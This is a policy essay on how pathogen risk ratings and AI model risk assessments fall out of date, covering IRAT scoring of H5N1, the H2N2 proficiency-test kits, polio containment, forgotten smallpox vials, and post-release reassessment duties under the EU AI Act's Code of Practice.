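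CDC multiplies each average score by its weight and adds the results. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) gives the full calculation for A/Texas/37/2024, the virus from the first person known to have caught H5N1 during the outbreak in US dairy cattle.

| Criterion | Average score | Emergence weight | Emergence points | Impact weight | Impact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 1.39 | 0.1429 | 0.68 |
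| Transmission in laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 1.35 | 0.0336 | 0.24 |
| Receptor binding | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.43 | 0.0646 | 0.19 |
| Population immunity | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 1.00 | 0.1929 | 1.76 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.59 | 0.0100 | 0.07 |
| Genomic analysis | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.42 | 0.0479 | 0.31 |
| Similarity to vaccine strains | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.23 | 0.0846 | 0.40 |
| Global distribution in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.21 | 0.0211 | 0.13 |
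| Disease severity | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.14 | 0.2929 | 1.97 |
| Antiviral treatment | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.03 | 0.1096 | 0.37 |
| **Total** | | | **5.79** | | **6.12** |

Both totals fall in the moderate band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9. The emergence score was 0.66 higher than that of the H5N1 virus CDC had assessed a year earlier, partly because the Texas virus spread through the air to four of six ferrets. Earlier viruses from the same branch of H5N1 had not shown significant airborne spread in any animal model. CDC still called the risk similar because the ranges of scores its experts considered acceptable overlapped.

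The moderate band is so wide that the virus could change seriously without leaving it. If the virus became able to bind well to human cells and experts raised that score from 3 to 10, the emergence total would rise by 1.00, to 6.79. If it became resistant to every drug, the impact total would rise by 0.72, to 6.84. Both totals are still moderate, even though the availability of treatment is one of the main differences between Risk Groups 3 and 4 in the NIH definitions. A real change of this kind would probably raise several scores at once, so the totals would likely rise by more than this.

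Missing data can also make a virus look safer than it is. When CDC scored H7N9, another bird flu, in April 2013, nobody yet knew how it spread between laboratory animals, and that criterion scored 1.0. A month later, with preliminary results, it scored 7.0. That change alone added 1.16 points to the emergence total, more than the total's net rise from 5.2 to 6.2. The virus may not have changed between the two assessments. Trock and colleagues acknowledge that missing information is a weakness of the tool and warn that its numbers can seem more precise than they are.

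In 2025, CDC scored two more H5N1 viruses. According to CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments*, a virus from California scored 5.59 for emergence and 5.91 for impact, and one from Washington State scored 5.21 and 6.0. Experts submitted those scores on 14 March (CDC, 2025), and CDC published them 49 days later, on 2 May.

### What the scores are for

According to CDC, the IRAT's purposes include deciding which new flu viruses to develop vaccines against, finding gaps in knowledge and directing money for pandemic preparation. Trock and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to stockpile a vaccine ingredient. Under the US pandemic influenza plan, the first trigger for an assessment is a newly identified flu virus in animals or people, and HHS uses the result to decide "whether and how to act". That phrase is broad enough to include laboratory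 safety, but CDC's listed purposes do not mention it.

WHO's equivalent is the Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA). It also combines weighted expert scores to estimate how likely a virus is to spread among people and how much harm it would do. The main difference is that WHO draws its experts from many countries and can assess a virus on behalf of governments that have no tool of their own. The two tools' assessments are not fully independent. *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports on H5N1 highly pathogenic avian influenza* (2026) describes a network of six US-funded research centres that supplies data for both.

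None of the rules behind the six main pathogen lists requires a list-keeper to consult an IRAT or TIPRA score, and no score automatically changes a risk group or biosafety level. Information can still reach the right person informally, because CDC produces the IRAT, co-writes the biosafety manual and helps run the select agent program, and USDA experts contribute scores. But CDC employees have no duty to pass scores to colleagues who work on the manual or the program.

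There are fair reasons not to make the link automatic. The IRAT measures the chance of a pandemic, while a risk group must also reflect the danger to people who handle the pathogen. A virus that kills laboratory workers but never spreads between people could score low for emergence and still need strict containment. The IRAT also covers only viruses now circulating in animals, so it excludes the human H2N2 strain of 1957, even though stocks of it survive in freezers.

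An IRAT score could reasonably prompt a new review of the select agent list without determining the outcome. The IRAT collects evidence on immunity, severity and treatment that CDC also has to weigh for the list, and sending each new assessment to the people who keep the list would take little effort.

### How H5N1 in dairy cattle came to light

H5N1 had been spreading among North American wild birds since late 2021. Most earlier reports described cattle as either resistant to influenza A or infected without visible illness, so few veterinarians had reason to test a sick cow for flu.

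Burrough, Magstadt and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza A(H5N1) Clade 2.3.4.4b Virus Infection*, describe how the disease was discovered. In February 2024, veterinarians heard about dairy cows in the Texas panhandle that were eating less and producing much less milk, which was thick and yellowish. Regional laboratories tested blood, urine, faeces, milk and nasal swabs but found no consistent cause. By early March, similar cases had appeared in Kansas and New Mexico.

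Cats provided the better clue. On one Texas farm, workers had fed milk from sick cows to about 24 cats, and more than half of them fell ill and died. Barbara Petersen, a veterinarian in Amarillo and a co-author of the paper, sent samples from cows and two dead cats to the diagnostic laboratory at Iowa State University. The samples arrived on 21 March, and the laboratory found influenza A in both species. The federal laboratory confirmed H5N1, and USDA announced the finding on 25 March.

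| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (estimate) | Virus passes from a wild bird to cattle | |
| February 2024 | Veterinarians hear of an unexplained illness | 1 to 3 months |
| 21 March 2024 | Samples reach Iowa State | 21 to 49 days |
| 25 March 2024 | USDA confirms H5N1 in cattle | 4 days |
| 1 April 2024 | Texas reports an infected dairy worker | 7 days |
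| 2 April 2024 | Genome of the worker's virus is public | 1 day |
| 26 June 2024 | Experts submit IRAT scores | 85 days |
| 9 August 2024 | CDC publishes the scores | 44 days |

The first date comes from genetic analysis. Nguyen, Hutter, Markin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and interstate spread of highly pathogenic avian influenza A(H5N1)*, compared virus genomes and found that farmers had spread the virus across the country by moving cattle that showed no symptoms. According to a summary from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they traced the outbreak to a single transmission from a wild bird in December 2023. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* gives a wider range, late 2023 or early 2024, and includes the possibility that another animal or contaminated milking equipment carried the virus from birds to cows. Few early samples exist, so researchers may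 never know the exact date.

If the virus began circulating in cattle in December, it spread for 12 to 16 weeks before federal confirmation. For most of that time, no one tested for influenza. Once the samples reached Iowa State, identifying the virus took four days. Several of the milk samples contained so much viral material that an influenza test on similar milk in February would probably have detected it.

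No reporting law clearly required anyone to act sooner. The veterinarians did not suspect a foreign or federally controlled disease, and the regional laboratories had no positive result to report. Surveillance depends on people who notice something odd and keep sending samples, as they did, but federal law left this largely to their persistence. A duty like the EU's would have made the drop in milk yield reportable to a veterinarian, but the report would not have shown the laboratory which virus to look for.

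Scientists outside government also waited for usable data. USDA's laboratory posted raw genetic sequences from cattle viruses, but the assembled genomes took an average of 41 days longer to appear in the main public database, according to *Nextstrain automates real-time phylogenetic analysis of open data*. A group at Scripps Research, which had no obligation to help, wrote software to assemble the genomes and published the results, so other scientists could track the outbreak without waiting.

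There is no equivalent date for laboratory safety, because the official ratings did not change. NIH already placed this family of H5N1 viruses in Risk Group 3, and highly pathogenic avian influenza was already on the select agent list. The revised select agent list came out in December 2024, 267 days after the federal confirmation, but it did not change the virus's status in response to the cattle outbreak. The virus's rating was already high, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to reclassify.

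The outbreak showed that a high rating helps little when nobody knows the pathogen is there. For several weeks, veterinary laboratories had no reason to treat the samples they received from sick herds as H5N1. If a virus started in Risk Group 2, someone would have to raise its rating as well as find it.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Detection in cattle has improved since then. In December 2024, USDA started a national programme that tests raw milk whether or not the cows look ill. A year later, the programme found a new spillover in a Wisconsin herd. The cows showed no illness and their milk production had not dropped, so a farmer's duty to report sick animals would not have caught the infection. *Isolation and characterization of a clade 2.3.4.4b genotype D1.1 H5N1 virus* estimates that the infection was several weeks old when it was found.

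Monitoring of people has been more uneven. *HPAI A(H5) Scenario-Based US Human Health Risk Assessment* (2026), by CORI, an outbreak-response centre at Johns Hopkins University, rated confidence in its risk scores as moderate in May 2026. Milk and wastewater testing supported the scores, but gaps in human testing and possible underreporting among farm workers made them less certain.

Budget cuts may have widened those gaps. In March 2025, CDC announced that it was cancelling about $12 billion in covid-related funding, some of which paid for local work on other infectious diseases. California sued, and its attorney general's office said Los Angeles County's health department would lose $45 million, part of which it had planned to spend on fighting bird flu. In the Los Angeles Times' *What's the prognosis for bird flu in 2026?* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen called the reduced capacity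 "a huge concern". CDC said it was using its flu surveillance systems to monitor H5 infections in people and that the risk to the public was low.

USDA lost experienced people too. In *Will the Wolf Ever Show Up?*, a retired USDA veterinarian and open critic of the administration, writing as hogvet51 (2026), describes heavy staff losses at APHIS and the retirement of its administrator and the country's chief veterinary officer. He also says that USDA immediately named acting replacements and kept a senior official for continuity, and he thinks well of two of the people who took over. The Wisconsin detection suggests that milk testing, at least, still worked in late 2025.

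The international route became less certain when the United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The government had already rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect for most other countries in September 2025. The amendments add a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", but keep the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over national decisions. It is unclear whether the earlier version of the Regulations still binds a country that has left WHO.

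US officials say they can protect the country's health by working directly with other governments. WHO says the US withdrawal makes both the United States and the rest of the world less safe. Governments can share the same information through direct agreements, but a country without one has no clear right to receive it. Some data still circulate. The joint assessment by FAO/WOAH/WHO (2026), issued in May, includes more than 3,700 US detections of H5 viruses in wild birds and over 400 poultry outbreaks since the previous assessment. Animal-health data go through WOAH, which is separate from WHO.

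Human cases in late 2026 give a more specific reason for concern. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026), dated 23 November, reported 75 US infections and three deaths since 2024, with no known spread between people, and kept its rating of the risk to the public at low. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026), a blog post that reproduces an assessment by the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), describes CDC's update as its first major one since June. Oregon reported another case two days after that update. By 1 December, ECDC knew the virus's genetic type and main mutations but said no further epidemiological details were available. Outside experts therefore had less information on human infections, the criterion with the greatest weight in the IRAT's emergence score.

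## Old laboratory stocks and the duty to look at them again

Disease surveillance detects pathogens that are infecting people or animals, so it cannot detect a virus in a freezer. A frozen virus can still become more dangerous as immunity to it fades and manufacturers leave it out of their vaccines.

At the start of an outbreak, one case infects about R₀ × s others, where s is the share of people without immunity. The outbreak grows only if that number is above 1. For a virus with an R₀ of 1.5, this happens once more than two-thirds of people lack immunity. Below that threshold, an outbreak from a laboratory escape would probably die out, but above it the same escape could start an epidemic. Nothing visible happens when the population passes the threshold, so no doctor or laboratory has anything to report.

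Human H2N2 influenza, which caused the 1957 pandemic, disappeared in 1968. In a statement that the Mail & Guardian reported in 2005, WHO said it expected people born after 1968 to have little or no immunity to it. The flu vaccines of 2005 did not cover H2N2. People born after 1968 were 36 or younger at the time of the statement and are 57 or younger in 2026.

### The H2N2 test kits

Clinical laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an outside organisation sends them unknown samples and checks their answers. From October 2004, some of these samples contained H2N2. Meridian Bioscience, a company in Ohio, sent them out for the College of American Pathologists (CAP) and three other US testing organisations, according to CIDRAP's *All H2N2 flu virus samples destroyed, CDC says*. CDC (2005) told laboratories in an alert that the information supplied with the kits did not mention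 H2N2. WHO said that testers normally use currently circulating viruses, and nobody fully explained why these kits contained a strain close to the 1957 one.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | Kits containing H2N2 start to go out |
| March 2005 | Canadian government researchers identify the virus |
| 8 April | Canada informs WHO and the US government; CAP asks laboratories to destroy the samples |
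| 12 April | WHO publicly urges destruction; Canada asks its laboratories to confirm it within 24 hours |
| 13 April | CDC sends an alert to US health officials and laboratories |
| 15 April | Canada extends its request to all kits received since October 2004 |
| 19 April | Officials are still tracing shipments in three countries |

In a statement reprinted by Infection Control Today, WHO counted 3,747 laboratories in 18 countries, all but 61 of them in the United States or Canada. *Worldwide laboratory distribution of influenza A/H2N2 virus* (2005), an alert in *Eurosurveillance*, gave the total as at least 3,686, which is WHO's figure without those 61. The true number was higher than either, because other test providers had also sent samples to US laboratories that WHO had not yet counted.

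Nobody had a duty to check test kits for extinct viruses, so the discovery depended on a laboratory doing more than the test required. Participants had to report whether a sample contained influenza A, influenza B or neither, but not the subtype, so a laboratory could pass without learning that it had handled a pandemic strain. The virus was discovered because someone submitted a sample to Canadian public health authorities, who characterised it fully, as CDC later described.

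The recall went fairly well. CIDRAP's *Some H2N2 virus samples lost in transit* (2005) reported missing shipments in Mexico, South Korea and Lebanon, where a package never arrived after one courier passed it to another. CDC eventually said that laboratories had destroyed all the samples. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *International response to the distribution of a H2N2 influenza virus* (2005) reported that the agency had detected no human infection by 12 April, and three days later the agency still judged the risk to be low (Public Health Agency of Canada, 2005).

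That judgement was reasonable for any one laboratory, but the number of laboratories mattered too. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of infecting a worker (an invented figure), the chance of at least one infection across 3,747 laboratories would be 31%. A small risk per laboratory can be acceptable for a few research groups but too high for a product sent to thousands of hospitals.

### Who could have raised the precautions

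H2N2 was classified at Biosafety Level 2 when the kits went out, and CAP officials said this made it legal to include. CDC and NIH could have recommended Level 3 for the virus in their biosafety manual. NIH could also have changed its risk group, and HHS could have put it on the select agent list, while WHO could only make requests.

All three US bodies had for years been able to reopen H2N2's rating, but the virus's disappearance in 1968 did not oblige anyone to do so. Even the regular reviews of the select agent list, whose rules date from 2003, can end without adding the virus.

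In its statement, WHO also called for a review of biosafety procedures for influenza viruses that have not circulated recently and to which most people would have no immunity. This would have been a useful general rule, because someone could check it against a list of subtypes without waiting for an accident. But this was a request, and WHO did not say who should do the checking.

Appendix B of the NIH Guidelines now puts human H2N2 from 1957 to 1968 in Risk Group 3. The US select agent list, in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, text as of August 2026), includes reconstructed forms of the 1918 pandemic virus but still omits this H2N2. A US company that takes no NIH money can therefore keep it without registering it as a select agent.

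The same gap affects test kits. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4*, a laboratory that identifies a select agent during diagnosis or proficiency testing must report it, and must submit the form within seven days. This rule would not apply if a laboratory found H2N2 in a kit today.

### What eradication sets in motion for polio

Polio has a much clearer arrangement. International certifiers have declared two of the three types of wild poliovirus, types 2 and 3, eradicated, while type 1 still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Once a type is gone, countries plan to stop giving the oral vaccine against it, because that vaccine contains live, weakened virus that can occasionally regain its ability to paralyse. Later generations then have less immunity in the gut, where the virus multiplies, so a laboratory escape could spread among them. The injected vaccine protects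 children from paralysis but does less to stop them passing the virus on.

WHO's member states agreed in 2015 to confine type 2 poliovirus to certified facilities. The current rules, in the 2022 fourth edition of WHO's Global Action Plan for Poliovirus Containment (GAPIV), cover all three wild types, strains that evolved from the vaccine, and the type 2 oral vaccine.

The work starts with a national search, in which health authorities ask laboratories what they hold. Each laboratory then destroys its poliovirus, transfers it or asks to keep it. The search has to go beyond vials labelled "polio", because stool samples collected to study another disease may contain poliovirus if they come from a place where polio was circulating at the time. The labels on those samples will not mention polio, so somebody has to know where and when they were collected.

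A health ministry or other national authority can designate a facility to keep poliovirus for a critical function, such as making vaccines. A national authority for containment then audits the facility against GAPIV. Denmark's containment coordinator, for example, works at the Center for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness, according to *Three facilities holding poliovirus achieve full containment certification*, published by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO.

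Certification has three stages. A certificate of participation confirms that the facility has joined the scheme, an interim certificate gives it time to fix remaining shortcomings, and a full certificate of containment confirms that it meets the requirements. The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, a panel of outside experts, reviews the national authority's work. This second check matters because a national authority may have to judge its own government's laboratories. The US authority, for example, is part of CDC, which also keeps poliovirus.

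GAPIV mainly changes the precautions around the virus, but it has also affected an official classification. The EU's 2019 list puts poliovirus type 2 in Group 3, citing WHO's action plan as the reason, while types 1 and 3 remain in Group 2. This is a rare case of a rating being raised because a pathogen had become scarcer.

### How far countries have complied

GPEI expects countries to have certified all their facilities by the end of 2026 (*Australia, Belgium, Hungary, Canada, France and Indonesia achieve poliovirus containment certification*). Most will miss that date. Of the 70 designated facilities, 10 had a full certificate on 3 August 2026 (GPEI, *Country progress towards poliovirus containment certification*, 2026).

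| Country | Designated facilities | Fully certified |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 0 |
| France | 10 | 1 |
| China | 7 | 0 |
| Russia | 7 | 0 |
| The other 16 countries | 24 | 9 |
| **Total** | **70** | **10** |

The four countries with the most facilities have 46 between them but only one full certificate. Seven countries have finished, but none has more than two facilities. Another twelve facilities have got no further than an interim certificate, and some of those certificates have expired. GPEI lists about 50 more in a single column, whether or not they have a valid certificate of participation, so readers cannot tell how many have stalled. The three groups add up to 72 because France and Japan each have one entry too many.

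Progress has been uneven. No facility had full certification in August 2020, and only one did by April 2025. GPEI's *Containment progress table* (2026) showed four in its January version and nine in its March version, but only one more facility qualified between March and August. At the average pace since January, about one a month, the remaining 60 would need another five years. Some may give up their stocks instead, which would remove them from the count. The United States plans full certification for only 11 of its 22 facilities.

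A facility without a certificate may still have good precautions and be waiting for an audit or finishing its paperwork. Mária Takács, who works on containment in Hungary, called meeting the requirements "a major undertaking" even though Hungary has only one facility. But until an auditor has checked, nobody outside the laboratory can be sure that the precautions are adequate.

WHO cannot close a laboratory that misses the deadline. Enforcement depends on national law, and a national authority may have little power of its own. Romania has not yet set up an authority, so certification of its one designated facility cannot begin. The United States has the most facilities, but poliovirus is not on its select agent list, so the strictest federal rules on keeping pathogens do not cover it.

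The timing has also been less orderly than planned. Type 2 strains that evolved from the oral vaccine still cause outbreaks, and countries use type 2 oral vaccine to stop them. The best reason for laboratories to spend heavily on containment now, even though people nearby may already be spreading the virus, is that preparation takes years. If laboratories started only after the last outbreak, their stocks would be poorly contained while immunity was falling.

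### Smallpox in a storage room

A search can also miss stocks of a pathogen that is famous and has been eradicated. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and governments agreed that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, should keep the virus. Other laboratories were supposed to destroy their stocks or hand them over.

On 1 July 2014, staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were clearing a cold storage room on NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move when they found boxes with more than 300 old vials. Six were labeled "variola", the virus that causes smallpox, and apparently dated from the 1950s. FDA had taken over the laboratory from NIH in 1972, and the vials had stayed there. CDC later grew live virus from two of the six.

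Smallpox had a known eradication date, an international agreement and two official stores of the virus. From 2003, US law also required anyone who held the virus to register. The vials were found because the laboratory was moving. None of these measures had led anyone to them, because a laboratory can report only the stocks it knows about.

An inventory questionnaire would probably have failed here too, because it would have gone to people who had never put smallpox in that room and had no reason to think anyone else had. A physical check of every box would have found the smallpox, but it costs far more, and staff may have to handle fragile vials without knowing what is in them.

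### A form for forgotten pathogens

Discoveries of this kind are fairly common. In its January 2024 proposal to revise the select agent rules, CDC said it knew of at least 100 cases since 2003 in which someone found a select agent they were not registered to hold. That is about five a year, counting only reported cases. In many of them, a researcher had left and nobody had taken over the samples. Some containers carried obsolete names for the pathogen. Others came from laboratories that had stopped using the material decades before the rules existed.

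CDC proposed to define a "discovery" and to require anyone who made one to report it immediately, whether or not they were registered for other agents. It also wanted clearer inventory records for agents in long-term storage, including who acquired the material, which freezer it is in and who has taken it out. These details would help whoever takes over when a researcher leaves.

CDC finished its review of the list in December 2024 but left the proposed discovery rule for separate rulemaking. As of 18 August 2026, it had not added the definition or the reporting duty to the parts of the rules where it had planned to put them.

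On 8 September 2026, CDC and USDA published a notice about a new Form 6 for reporting discoveries of forgotten samples, with comments due by 9 November, according to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by the compliance-training company Learn Laws. People now report discoveries on Form 3, which the agencies designed for thefts, losses and releases. With a dedicated form, the agencies could record how each sample came to be forgotten and look for patterns. Learn Laws describes the duty to report immediately as still a proposal.

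The form would improve what happens after a discovery, but it would not make anyone look. It also covers only select agents, so a forgotten box of H2N2 would fall outside it. Anyone who fills it in admits to having held a select agent without registration, which can bring civil or criminal penalties, and CDC says it would use the reports partly to assess violations. A laboratory manager who finds an old vial may therefore be tempted to sterilise it and say nothing. That would deal with the vial, but any others left by the same researcher would stay hidden. Lenient treatment for people who report promptly would reduce this temptation, but promising it to everyone would weaken the incentive to keep proper records.

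### Why reassessment needs an inventory

Changing a pathogen's rating improves safety only if the people who hold it find out. Because CAP knew which laboratories had taken its tests, it could write to thousands of them the day Canada raised the alarm. It had no similar list of research freezers that contained H2N2 from other sources.

Adding a pathogen to a control list can create an inventory of who holds it. When HHS added the original SARS virus and two other viruses to the select agent list in October 2012, it gave everyone who held them until 4 December to notify CDC. Unregistered laboratories had until the following April to meet all the requirements. SARS had not infected anyone since 2004, so by then its danger lay mostly in laboratories. Within about two months, the rule gave CDC a list of the holders who knew what they had and had heard about the change.

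Licensing can provide part of an inventory in advance. Canada licenses work with pathogens from Risk Group 2 upwards, so its regulator knows which laboratories to contact. But a licence that names only a risk group does not show which viruses a laboratory holds. The regulator would still have to ask, and a laboratory with poor records might not know.

For polio, countries know to search for remaining stocks of a type once it is officially declared eradicated. They learn from the search who holds the virus, and the certifiers make delays visible. Enforcement is the scheme's weakest part, as the August figures show, and the search can still miss unlabelled samples. The scheme would also be hard to copy for every pathogen, because eradication is rare and most viruses that fade from circulation do so without an official date.

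The duty to review old stocks would be easiest to extend to influenza, because laboratories already track which subtypes infect people. The body that keeps a pathogen list could review the rating of any human subtype that had not circulated for, say, ten years, and ask laboratories whether they still held it. Under that rule, H2N2 would have come up for review in 1978, 26 years before Meridian put it in a test kit.

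## What AI developers must check after release

A laboratory with a frozen virus learns how the world has changed around it mostly from health agencies. An AI developer can find out much more for itself. It holds the model's weights, and when customers use the model through the developer's own servers, it can keep records of their requests and the model's answers. It can rerun an old test with new tools at any time. If the result is bad, it can add safeguards, limit who may use the model or withdraw it. Nobody else has all of these powers, so the developer is the natural first candidate for noticing hazard drift. (The developer of an open-weight model has fewer of them, because other people run the copies.)

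The developer also has the most to lose from noticing that its model has become more dangerous, because a higher risk rating may oblige it to pay for stronger safeguards or stop selling a popular product. CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed to recent assessments in which almost no developer had defined how much risk it would accept. Each company can therefore decide this when it already has a product to release, and CSET thought it easy to see how commercial interests might get in the way of caution.

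Developers can reply that they know their models best, and that a disaster traced to an old model would cost them far more than retesting it. They can also point out that several of them have agreed to show a regulator their reasoning. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's voluntary code, though Meta refused to sign. This agreement is more persuasive than the appeal to self-interest, because a company that has not retested its model does not know how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

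### The duty in EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Regulators presume a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55* of the Act, reproduced online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

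The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development, release or use, so it continues after release. But Article 55 sets no interval for reassessment and lists no events that require it. The detailed triggers are in the Code of Practice of July 2025. Developers that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

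The law could also stop covering older models, because it defines systemic risk by capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules. They feared that hundreds of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and they urged the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier. That would spare regulators a lot of unproductive work, but it could end a developer's duty once a model falls behind its newest rivals, even if better tools have made the model more dangerous than it was at release.

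The models with the oldest test results are also the last to face enforcement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can demand information, test models and order recalls from 2 August 2026. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, adds that enforcement starts only in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules began.

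### How signatories are supposed to notice a change

The Code's safety chapter (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*) combines continuous light checks with occasional full assessments. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. Signatories must complete a full assessment before they release a model and whenever its Model Report, the document that justifies the release to the EU AI Office, needs an update.

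Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points". Each developer chooses the trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework. The Code's examples are time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the computing power available when the model runs, and what the model can access or do. If a developer leaves a model alone, time is the only one of these triggers that is certain to prompt a test, and developers don't have to use a time-based trigger.

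The light tests are also exempt from a standard that full assessments must meet. In a full assessment, testers must try to get the most out of the model by adapting its prompts, tools and computing power, and must at least match what a malicious user could manage. The exemption keeps the light tests easy enough to run often, but an automated test that still uses last year's harness will give roughly last year's score, no matter how much the tools outside the company have improved.

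Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 could fill this gap. Signatories must collect information on the model's capabilities, behaviour and effects, partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update. The Code gives eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account, but they don't have to adopt any particular one.

Several of the methods, including feedback, incident forms and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records, depend on people who already use the model. A developer that studies its records might notice customers running the model inside unfamiliar software, but the records can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried to use. Other methods could give an earlier warning. Developers can watch software repositories, known malware and public forums, pay people who find flaws, or support outside research and public leaderboards. They must also give some independent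 evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models.

Measure 3.1 of the Code creates a more active duty to search. Signatories "will search for and gather" information not tied to one model, for example through literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases and forecasts of computing trends. None of the rules behind the six pathogen lists expressly requires anything similar. But this search is part of the full assessment. After release, a full assessment normally starts because the developer already has reason to think something has changed, or because a six-monthly update is due for one of its most capable models.

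Developers must also leave a safety margin when they decide that a risk is acceptable. The Code's reasons for the margin include capability improvements after the assessment and tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The margin protects people even when nobody notices that a model has improved. But the Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, and better tools can use it up without anyone knowing. To choose a sensible margin, a developer would need to know how far the scores of its earlier models rose after release, which it can learn only by retesting them.

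### Conditions stated in advance

Measure 7.2 deals with hazard drift most directly. It requires the developer to explain in detail in the Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to release because it loses track of a cyberattack after about twenty steps. One obvious condition for reassessing the model would be the appearance of free software that helps it keep track for longer. If the developer put that condition in writing, an employee could check whether such software exists and test the model with it, rather than wonder whether the model has become more dangerous in general.

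The method works only for changes that somebody can foresee. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that ways of anticipating misuse are immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other software. Developers also write their own conditions, and they may prefer vague ones that are rarely met.

Outsiders usually cannot check the conditions. The developer gives the AI Office the full Model Report but publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the assessment results and safeguards in general terms, but the Code does not require it to include the conditions. A programmer who released the software in the example might therefore not know that it had undermined a developer's safety case. CSET criticised the limited disclosure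 because it reduces outside scrutiny. However, publishing a precise list of conditions could show attackers what to build. Developers could still publish the less sensitive ones.

The AI Office can read the conditions, but it may not have been looking for signs that they have been met. When the Code was published in July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter warned that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" on the Office's behalf. They recommended a foresight unit of technical experts and a safety unit of 100 staff.

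### Grounds for updating a Model Report

Measure 7.6 requires an update if the developer has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground for an update | Who may cause the change |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer stated in advance has come about | Developer or outsiders |
| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will | Developer, through further training; developer or outsiders, through new tools or more computing power |
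| People use the model in materially different ways or build it into different software | Mostly customers |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | Users, or another company's model |
| Old tests no longer reflect real use, test methods have improved, or the assessment looks inaccurate for another reason | Mostly researchers and toolmakers |

All five grounds can apply to a model that its developer has not changed. The Code therefore covers hazard drift much more explicitly than the examples in OpenAI's framework, which all start with something OpenAI does. The last ground is especially useful because it does not require anyone to have been harmed. A new test showing that an old one underestimated a model can be enough.

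The word "materially" excludes small changes, which is sensible for a duty that leads to weeks of work. But a developer could use it to dismiss five small improvements in outside tools one at a time. The word is better read as applying to their combined effect, because the measure concerns the state of the justification and not the size of the latest change.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the full assessment and the update before customers get the new version. When the change comes from outside, the update should follow "within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer becomes aware of the grounds for it. For example, OpenAI designed the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores. If an adapter had a similar effect on a dangerous ability, and OpenAI planned to offer it with the model, the Code would require OpenAI to finish the assessment first. If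 an outsider published the same adapter, people would be using it before the assessment began.

The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, so testing alone may take even a prompt developer a month. The developer then has five business days to send the AI Office a confirmed update. It doesn't always have to wait for the results before it protects people. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model if it judges a risk unacceptable or can foresee that it soon will be.

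A developer that collects little information about its model after release may not have "reasonable grounds to believe" that its report is out of date, so it could leave the report unchanged for a long time without clearly breaching Measure 7.6. The threshold is slightly lower for British employers, who need only have reason to suspect that a biological risk assessment is out of date.

The Code partly closes this loophole with a separate duty to monitor. A developer that ignored a widely used new tool might have no grounds to update its report, but it would have trouble showing that its monitoring was "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which is stricter than the everyday meaning. The best case against such a developer would therefore be that it failed to monitor properly. A regulator would have to prove what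 competent monitoring would have found, which is difficult without information from outside the company.

One overlooked change can affect several models. The Code lets a developer do less work on a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". A model released before the Code can serve as the reference without going through the Code's full assessment, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If new tools later make the reference model dangerous, models that the developer compared with it may be dangerous too. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped, which is a long time when the problem may already affect models on sale.

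### Who is responsible inside the company

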